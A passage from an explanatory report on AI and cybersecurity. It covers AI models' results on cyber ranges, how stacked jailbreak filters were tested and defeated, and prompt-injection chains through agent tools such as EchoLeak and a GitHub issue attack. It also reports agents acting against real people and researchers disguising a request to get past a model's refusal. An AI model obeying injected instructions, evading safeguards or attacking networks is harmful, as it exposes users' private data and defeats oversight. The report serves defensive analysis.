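The number of pairs that work is probably much lower than 273, because both flaws have to be present in the same version of Chrome on the same operating system. An escape may need more control over the renderer than a particular flaw provides, and some renderer flaws may get an attacker only as far as V8's inner sandbox. The demonstrated attack used four flaws, two to control the renderer and two to escape it. So 273 is an upper limit on working pairs, but there could be more working chains than that, because some of the 62 flaws may work only in groups of three or four.

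The 13 fixes also block every chain only if attackers are limited to the flaws on Anthropic's list. A new escape through the operating system or the hardware, like those Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, could in principle combine with any unfixed renderer flaw. The Windows kernel exploits in Xiao and colleagues' experiment wouldn't necessarily work as such an escape, because they started with an ordinary user's rights and the renderer has fewer.

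The 62 fixes show that the same search can help both attackers and defenders. It gave Anthropic the parts for an attack and Google a list of repairs. Carlini and colleagues expect models to help defenders more in the long run, once developers use them to find flaws before releasing code, but warn of a difficult period first. The calculation based on Anderson's model gave the same pattern.

### Thirty-two steps

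Browser exploits test whether a model can get through a few difficult layers. An attack on a company network usually has many more steps, most of them easier, and AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the AI starts without any credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

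In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first range in 3 of 10 runs. AISI describes these networks as small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them.

The completion rates give a rough estimate of the model's reliability per step if we assume that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the model gets only one try at each. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then p³². Completing 3 runs in 10 implies a success rate of about 96% per step (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and completing 6 in 10 implies about 98% (0.984³² ≈ 0.60). On these assumptions, an increase of about two percentage points in the success rate per step doubled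 the completion rate.

Adding steps to an attack protects a network less when the attacker completes each step more reliably. Doubling the attack to 64 equally difficult steps would cut the completion rate of the earlier version of Mythos Preview by 70%, from 30% to 9%, but that of the newer version by only 40%, from 60% to 36%.

However, ten runs is a very small sample. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true completion rate between about 7% and 65%, so the success rate per step could be between 92% and almost 99%.

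The steps are probably not equally hard either. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog post summarizing AISI's April results, gives an average of 22 steps across ten runs. If three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. If the steps were independent and equally hard, we would expect the failed runs to average only about 12. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that the early steps were easier and a few later ones stopped several runs.

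The assumption that the model can't retry is the least realistic. An agent on an undefended network can try again after most failures. If it gets three tries at every step, it needs only a two-in-three chance of success on each try to finish 3 runs in 10. The same agent would finish about 1 run in 430,000 if a defender stopped the attack at the first failed try. Real defenders are nowhere near that good, but the calculation shows that we can learn little from these results about a network where someone is watching.

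Models that anyone can download are weaker, but they are gaining similar abilities. In July, AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, got as far on the same range as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A company can monitor or block customers who use its model for attacks, but it can't do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

### A network with no planted route

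The Last Ones is limited as a test of layered defence because its designers built in a working route for the model to find. A model could succeed on it and still be unable to find a route through a network whose designers had tried to leave none.

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for the office, for network management and for research. SpecterOps, the company that develops BloodHound, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitored each machine for attacks. The model had to take control of the research systems without any hints about how to do it.

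AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

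The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, which is probably the time of the fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested those theories with experiments, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

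This is the strongest evidence so far that the labour of finding a route no longer protects a well-built network by itself. But the network was missing several of its intended layers:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly. They were supposed to break into the outer machines first.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that makes stored credentials harder to steal, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
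- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- Nobody, human or AI, responded to alarms.

The models' own safeguards were off too. All 23 successful runs attacked the same network, so they show how reliably the models could break into that network but don't indicate what proportion of hardened networks they could breach. A single weakness that AISI overlooked might explain every success. But AISI considers the results a minimum, since better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide might help them do more.

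Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the results didn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. His advice, none of which he claimed was new, included fixing flaws within hours instead of days and responding quickly to suspicious activity.

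Testing models against such a team is difficult partly because the tests can be dangerous. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. This was one of several such incidents in 2026, including the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring by people or programs. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger barriers between parts of the network and will test attackers who start outside it separately from those who start inside. The changes he lists don't include a team of defenders.

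## Experiments on stacked safeguards around AI models

The models that solved Zero Energy ran without their usual safeguards. Customers normally reach such a model only through several layers, which its developer hopes will stop them from using it to attack networks or build weapons. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past these layers. A typical stack has four of them:

| Layer | What it should catch | What can get past it |
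|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Plainly harmful requests | A request in a form the training didn't cover |
| A filter on what goes in | Harmful requests and known tricks, before the model answers | A request that looks harmless until the model starts to answer |
| A filter on what comes out | Harmful answers, whatever the request looked like | An answer that makes sense only next to the request |
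| Monitoring of accounts | People who keep trying, or who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests | Someone who needs few tries or has many accounts |

The filters are usually *classifiers*, language models that a developer has trained to score a text for harmfulness instead of answering it.

These layers can have a lot in common. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its two filters. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model then produced example requests and answers for each subject, and both filters learned from them. If the list leaves out a dangerous subject, both filters are likely to miss it. Anthropic also built the first version of both filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding. A filter as capable as the model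 should be able to understand any disguised request that the model can understand, but a trick that confuses one of the three may also confuse the others.

The layers also share the software that connects them. During testing, a programming mistake let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, or about a hundred words, after the output filter had flagged an answer. This made one report look like a complete jailbreak. A better filter wouldn't have helped, because the existing one had worked.

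### From 14% to 0.5%

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Someone building a weapon needs many detailed answers, and a universal jailbreak provides them all. To look for one, the researchers invited 405 people to attack the first version of the filters, offering up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

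This version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have sold it.

To find out how much each layer contributed, the researchers took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and replayed them with different layers in place:

| Layers in place | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
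| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The input filter stopped about six in seven of the prompts that got past refusal training, and the output filter stopped three in four of the rest. Testing whether the two filters fail independently would also require the output filter's results without the input filter in front of it. The first row is low probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

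The 0.5% is also a rate per prompt, and attackers can send as many prompts as they like. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 200 on average to get one harmful answer. That is much less reassuring than 0.5% sounds, though still far from a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests using kinds of attack left out of its training, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Those attacks were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to the system, and the long human test had used the earlier version, which was too strict for practical use.

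### One filter instead of two

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had found a gap between the input and output filters. Some attacks scattered pieces of a request through a longer text, so the input filter didn't detect it. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which the output filter passed because it checked the answer without the question.

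The researchers replaced the pair with a single filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, alongside the question. They measured the protection by counting serious holes, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The single filter had less than half as many serious holes per try as the pair, so protection seems to have improved with one layer fewer. It cost 50% more to run, and two later designs brought the cost down:

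| System | Tries by testers | Serious holes | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last column includes any requests the filters were right to refuse, so the share of wrongly refused requests can't be higher than the figure shown there.

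The number of holes is small in every row. At the older pair's rate, we would expect about four holes in the single filter's 226,000 tries, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 holes in about 993,000 tries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. However, the questions and the payments to testers changed between rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

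Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Their one serious hole took 30 hours to find.

### Cheap filters first

The two systems that use less compute are *cascades*. A lightweight filter checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. In the final system, the first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It uses almost no compute and sends on about 5.5% of the traffic.

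A cascade differs from the usual defence in depth because the second filter checks only what the first one flags, and the second filter's decision is final. Suppose two filters each miss 1 attack in 100 and fail independently. If both check everything and either can block, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. In a cascade, the first filter lets through 1 attack in 100, and the second clears about 1 in 100 of those the first flagged. About 1 attack in 50 therefore gets through, which is worse than with either filter alone. However, a cascade is cheaper to run and raises fewer false alarms.

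Developers can reduce this problem by making the first filter very sensitive. In the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues had it send about 10% of traffic to the second stage, far more than any service could refuse. But an attack that the first filter doesn't flag still gets through.

This happened often in a cascade called GuardChain, which Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* GuardChain checks prompts in three stages. The first looks for fixed patterns, and the second is a statistical classifier that relies mostly on which words a prompt contains. The third is Mamba, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor. The second stage classifies a prompt when its confidence is high and passes the other prompts to Mamba.

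The researchers argued for combining such different classifiers after comparing Mamba with another word-based one. The two complement each other to some extent, but they share at least five times as many mistakes as they would if they failed independently. Each was wrong on about 4% of 5,924 test prompts, so independent failures would give about 10 shared mistakes. The researchers reported that 23% of the mistakes overlapped, which means about 55 shared mistakes if that is a share of one classifier's mistakes, or about 90 if it is a share of all the mistakes that either made. They were therefore too generous in taking the overlap as confirmation that the two fail on different prompts.

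The 23% also applies only to prompts from the same collections the classifiers had trained on. For a harder test, Majhi and colleagues kept five collections out of the word-based classifier's training and drew 3,196 attacks from them. The first two stages alone would have let 2,307 of these through, or 72%. Mamba checked about a fifth of the prompts and caught another 397 attacks, leaving 1,910 that got past the whole cascade. When Mamba alone checked every prompt, it missed only about 80 attacks.

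Mamba may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers tested one trained copy of it on everything, and its training may have included the five collections. But even a perfect last stage can't catch attacks that never reach it. Novel attacks are the most likely to need another check, and in these tests the second stage often classified them as harmless with high confidence.

The cascade also scored lower than its best single stage on familiar prompts, and slightly lower on prompts with deliberately garbled spelling. Its advantage is its lower cost, which Majhi and colleagues estimated at $3.58 per million requests on the unfamiliar prompts, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

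Cunningham and colleagues found better evidence that different kinds of filter can help each other. On about 7,000 conversations from human testers, two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less computation. All of them had learned from the same kind of examples, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the model's internal activity while the classifiers read the text, an example of what Littlewood and Strigini call forced diversity.

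### When the attacker adapts

All the GuardChain results come from fixed lists of prompts. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that take account of the layers. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI and from AISI, built their own pipeline because companies keep the details of theirs secret. They guarded Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download, with one filter on the input and one on the output. Their best filters were copies of Gemma 2, an ordinary Google model, given instructions and a few examples. These did better than ShieldGemma, a filter that Google had specially trained from the same model.

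The test conditions favoured the defender. The researchers let the pipeline refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most services. They also used a set of requests with no innocent purpose, so the filters didn't have to judge doubtful cases.

Published attacks aimed at the pipeline as a single system succeeded on none of these requests, but an attack that targeted the layers separately succeeded on 71%.

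A developer who had stopped after the first test would have reported perfect protection. We would expect this gap from the earlier calculation about feedback, since an attacker who can work on one layer at a time adds up the effort for each layer instead of multiplying it. The 71% may not carry over to commercial systems, because this pipeline judged each answer without its question and only once the answer was complete, while Anthropic's newer filters read both together as the model writes. But McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in the safeguards around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on one component at a time.

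Scores for single filters can be misleading even without an adaptive attacker. In GuardChain's harder test, 97% of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985 out of 1. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984 and blocked all 100 harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored zero. Its categories cover harmful subjects, but many of the test prompts told the model to ignore its rules without naming one. Llama Guard 3 might be excellent for its own purpose but add nothing to a stack meant to stop these attacks.

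McKenzie and colleagues gave developers several pieces of advice:

- Make every refusal look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which layer is responsible. The model itself could write the refusal when a filter blocks something.
- Run every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time gives nothing away.
- Don't publish the filters or close relatives of them, or let outsiders query them separately, because attackers could practise on them.
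- Train the filters on private data, or build them from a private model, so that they differ from anything attackers can download.

The advice to run every layer every time conflicts with using cascades, which save money by skipping the expensive filter for most conversations. A developer could hide the difference in response time by delaying all answers equally, but customers would notice the wait.

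### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its own specialists need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. Davies (2025) put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours in a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

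The improvement is also uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological weapons but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the gains to developers' effort, such as adding separate filters, and found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Developers have therefore stacked much stronger safeguards around a few subjects than around the rest.

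Tests of safeguards against cyber misuse had similar results in 2026. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, Forkast reported. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's safety document for the model by the security company Penligent.

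Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That figure combines the time of many people with varying skill, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's six or seven hours, which is how long its specialists took to succeed. Paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage system in 569,000 tries, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A large number of testing hours is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers can do.

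### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Defenders can argue that an imperfect layer is still useful. Even the STACK attack succeeded less often against the guarded model than the best published attack did against the same model without filters. Needing seven hours of expert work will also deter many people who would have spent ten minutes on an attack.

A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the disguises that had got past the older filters on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. An amateur who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would struggle to use either. But this protection isn't dependable. According to Penligent, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking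 tests.

An attacker is less likely to complete a project that has many steps. Sharma and colleagues' most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, they would get detailed answers at all ten steps of a project only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The researchers gave a similar calculation as an illustration and warned that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. The calculation would not apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because a method that works at one step would probably work at the next.

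Failed tries also leave traces, so the experiments probably understate the protection of a full stack. Anthropic invited its testers to keep attacking after the filters had blocked them, but a company that monitors accounts can close an attacker's account. Testers found one serious hole in the final system in about 198,000 tries. If the filters flagged nearly every try and the company closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker would need almost 2,000 accounts to make 198,000 tries. But specialists need far fewer tries, and McKenzie and colleagues note that attackers who prepare on a different system are less likely to attract attention.

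A company can block a jailbreak for all its customers at once because it runs the model on its own computers, so there is no 43-day wait for someone else to install a patch. But the fix may stop only one version of the attack. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

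## Chains through the tools connected to AI systems

A jailbreak needs a user who wants the model to misbehave. Once an AI system can read email, open files and operate other programs, an attacker can also make it misbehave while an honest user is using it. The attacker does this through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material the system reads so that the system obeys it as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the model to forward the others to a stranger.

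This can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and must rely on its training alone to decide which parts are orders. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them inside a language model. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software risks, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for AI agents, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

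An injected instruction can do little harm in a chatbot that only answers questions. It becomes a link in a chain when the system has *tool integrations*, which let it read from or act on other programs or services. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the action, such as an address and the text of a message. Ordinary software then carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model selects its next step.

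Developers used to write each of these connections separately. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for them. A company can write one MCP server, a program that describes its service's tools, and any AI application that follows the standard can use those tools. A user can now easily connect a mailbox from one company, a file store from another and a web browser from a third. Each company may have checked its own tools carefully, but probably none has checked this combination.

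### Sixty combinations of twelve tools

Suppose a company's assistant has twelve tools. Four read text that outsiders can write, such as web pages and support tickets. Five read private data, such as contracts and payroll records, and three send something out, such as an email or a web request. In a harmful chain, the assistant uses one tool of each kind to read the attacker's text, open a private file and send its contents out. There are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 such chains.

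None of these chains needs a software flaw. The company wants the assistant to read tickets, open contracts and send email, and the harm comes from doing all three on a stranger's instructions. A reviewer who examines the twelve tools one at a time therefore finds nothing to fix. Examining all 66 pairs wouldn't help either, because the attack takes at least three tools. The reviewer would have to examine the 220 possible groups of three, 60 of which are harmful.

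Every harmful chain needs a sender, so removing the three senders would break all 60 chains. This is the minimum cut, but it leaves an assistant that can't send anything. A better rule blocks the three senders only after the assistant has read outside text in the same session, meaning one continuous task or conversation in which the model can still see what it read earlier. This rule also breaks all 60 chains, but the assistant can still email a contract to the company's lawyer if it has read nothing from outside in that session. It can also compare a support ticket with the customer's file, as long as a person sends the reply. The rule works even if nobody recognises the attacker's text as malicious.

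Connecting a fourth sender adds 4 × 5 = 20 chains, for a total of 80. The rule closes these too, but only if someone adds the new tool to the list of senders. If an employee connects a calendar without noticing that it can email invitations to outside addresses, the assistant has 20 open chains that the company believes are closed.

Listing the tools correctly is hard because a tool can belong to more than one group. A mailbox, for example, holds private data but also receives text from strangers. Suppose one of the five private sources is a mailbox and the company forgets to list it as a source of outside text too. An attacker's email can then lead the assistant to read any of the five sources and send the data through any of the three sending tools without triggering the rule, which leaves 15 chains open. A tool that both reads and sends email provides all three abilities by itself.

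Outside text can also carry over from one session to another. If the assistant saves notes about a web page in an internal file and reads them a week later, the new session has taken in outside text even though it opened only that file.

### An email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security published an attack on it that they called EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, or even open the message, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attack crossed four boundaries:

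| Boundary | What stood in the way | How the attack got past |
|---|---|---|
| From an outside email to the model | A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI |
| From the email to private data | Nothing, since Copilot is meant to search both | The email covered many subjects, so that ordinary questions would retrieve it |
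| From the model to a link in its answer | A check that removed links to outside websites | The link used a less common notation that the check missed |
| From the employee's browser to the attacker | A list of addresses from which the browser could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched other addresses on request |

The injected text instructed the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the browser requested the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

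EchoLeak therefore involved some flaws. Microsoft gave the chain a CVE number, and three of the four rows describe a safeguard that didn't work as intended. But these safeguards were needed only because Copilot combined strangers' email with private files. A review of Copilot's tools might also have missed the sender, because few people would think of displaying a picture as sending a message. In the example with twelve tools, overlooking one sender leaves 20 chains open.

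Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. A better link check would stop the published version of the attack. Refusing to load any image whose address the model had written would be a broader fix, because it would stop every attack that gets data out through an image.

### A public issue and a private repository

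GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can usually report a problem in a public repository by posting an *issue*. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could use an issue to steal private data from someone whose AI agent was connected to GitHub's MCP server.

The owner of a public repository asked the agent to look at the open issues. One issue contained the attacker's instructions, which crossed the first boundary, from a stranger's text to the model, when the agent read them. The agent crossed the second boundary by opening the owner's private repositories, and the third by copying what it found into a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. In the demonstration, the agent revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plans to move abroad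 and the owner's salary.

One integration supplied all three abilities, and the owner had authorised the agent to use each one. Invariant pointed out that GitHub couldn't solve this by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. Invariant suggested limiting each session to one repository, so that an agent working on a public repository can't open a private one. Giving the agent credentials for only the public repository would have a similar effect. Both fixes stop the agent at the second boundary instead of the third, so it can still propose changes to the code, which is probably why the owner is using it.

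By default, the application in the demonstration asks the user to approve each use of a tool. But Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow", which turns that layer off.

Sometimes a product automates the first step. Hacktron, a security company, lists a prompt injection in GitHub's programming assistant, also called Copilot, in its *Security research & insights*. If a repository's maintainer clicked a button to have the assistant work on an issue, the assistant opened a new workspace and followed the issue's text.

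Broad permissions also make ordinary software flaws worse. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, that could expose the tokens it used to log in to GitHub. An attacker could hide hostile code in the name of a branch, which is a separate line of work within a repository, and steal the tokens of several people working on the same project. The attacker's access would then depend on how many repositories the victim's company had let Codex use. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

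### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

The third case used an AI agent as the last link in a longer chain. On 25 July 2026, three researchers got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code, less than 72 hours after they started. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how they crossed three boundaries:

1. *From a picture to the forum's server.* The forum runs on software called Discourse, which used a library called libheif to read certain kinds of picture. A memory-corruption flaw in the library let the researchers run their own code on the server by uploading a picture.
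2. *From the server to employees' accounts.* The forum used *single sign-on*, which lets people log in to several services with one account. According to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, the tokens it received when people logged in also gave access to their ChatGPT and Codex accounts.
3. *From an account to the code.* One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private repositories. The researchers used the employee's account to ask Codex for a harmless pull request in the main internal repository, and it made one.

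The first step needed a software flaw, and the second needed an overly broad permission. The third needed only a request, because the employee's account was allowed to ask Codex to do what it did.

Discourse had a fix two days after receiving the report, and it began running its picture-processing software in a sandbox. OpenAI fixed the login problem in about 14 hours and, as C5N reports, cancelled the affected sessions. OpenAI's fix closed more of the routes to its code than repairing the forum alone would have, because, as Hacktron points out, a break-in at any other service with the same login would have given the same access. However, OpenAI's fix did not protect other websites that use Discourse.

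The libheif flaw is another weakness that a list would have missed. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they didn't describe the change as a security fix and the flaw had no CVE number. The version of Linux that Discourse used still included the old code.

The researchers relied heavily on Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the library lacked some fixes and wrote an exploit, but it worked only with ASLR turned off. ASLR is a standard protection that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps things in memory. Several more sessions with the same model failed to get past it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and within three hours the new model had produced an exploit that worked on the researchers' Mac. By the next morning, it had adapted the exploit and broken into a forum they had set up on Discourse's hosting service. Because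 Opus 5 had refused to write exploits for remote computers, the researchers disguised the forum as part of a hacking competition.

The researchers also used libheif against other companies. The project took two months and cost less than $3,000 in model fees. As far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed, although the researchers sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. They say skilled human guidance was still important.

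Hacktron sells AI-assisted security testing, so it benefits from the publicity, and it says on its *Mídia* page that OpenAI has since become a partner. But OpenAI confirmed its fix and paid a $6,500 bounty, which is good evidence that the login problem was real. OpenAI also said that its bounty programme had excluded the forum and that it paid only for the flaw on its own side. According to C5N, Hacktron claims to have stopped without examining any source code, while OpenAI found in its review limited reading of metadata and code-change records.

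In this chain, Codex received its instructions from what looked like its real user, not through prompt injection, so a rule about outside text would not have stopped the attack. Requiring a second proof of identity before an agent changes internal code might have stopped it, unless the stolen login also supplied that proof.

### Removing an ability or checking each step

Willison generalised the problem with outside text in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The three ingredients are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who gets it to read their text, so he advised users to avoid the combination. He was particularly worried about MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and so may lead them to combine all three without realising it.

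In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. Meta modeled the rule on one from Chromium, whose developers try not to combine untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors and high privileges in the same piece of code.

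The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes actions such as deleting files, so the rule is useful against sabotage as well as theft. But Willison noticed that an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things has only two of the properties, yet a stranger could still get it to do damage. Meta had labelled this combination safe in a diagram and changed the label to "lower risk" after his criticism.

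The alternative is to leave all the tools connected and try to catch the attack at each step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes several ways to do this. Developers can train the model to ignore orders in documents, mark outside text, or repeat the user's request after it. They can also have another model remove suspicious sentences before the assistant reads the text. These defences are often easy to add, and the assistant keeps all its abilities. However, they generally depend on what a model has learned, so they can't guarantee that an attack will be stopped.

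In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates reported in the original tests were usually near zero. McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result when they attacked one filter at a time.

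An attacker can also keep sending different emails until one gets past a filter. Blocking tools that can send data in any session that has read outside text works however many emails arrive, but it fails if someone forgets a tool or puts it on the wrong list. Even a simple malicious email can then succeed. A company can sensibly use both defenses, because a filter gives some protection against mistakes in the lists.

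### Deciding the steps before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. CaMeL lets an assistant keep all three abilities but controls how they work together. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but never the outside text, while the *quarantined* model reads that text but can't use any tools.

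Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and email the summary to the colleague. Ordinary software then runs the program. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but they can't add a fourth step that emails a stranger, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the notes. If the program has branches, the notes can influence which one runs but can't create a new one.

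Fixing the steps in advance doesn't prevent every attack. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker can replace that address with another. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks policies before using a tool. For example, a policy can forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

People have to write these policies and may not cover everything. *CaMeLoT* criticises the policies as "procedural and temporally local", apparently because each check concerns one use of a tool at one moment. It proposes checking a plan before the assistant carries it out, using temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. This approach seems well suited to the 60 harmful chains, where the harm depends on what happened earlier in the session.

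*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 tasks, such as handling email, and 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is about 75 tasks instead of 81, a net loss of roughly one in twelve. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls this "comparable task performance". It is a small sacrifice for protecting payroll records, but people who use an assistant all day would probably notice the extra failures.

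Some of those failures follow from the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email from the manager says, the privileged model can't plan the steps, because it isn't allowed to see the email. Such requests are also among the most dangerous, because they tell the assistant to follow instructions that arrive by email.

Any drop in task completion caused by a defence has to be compared with how quickly models are improving. When AgentDojo came out in 2024, the models of the time completed less than 66% of its tasks with no attack and no defence. A year later, CaMeL completed a larger share with its protections on.

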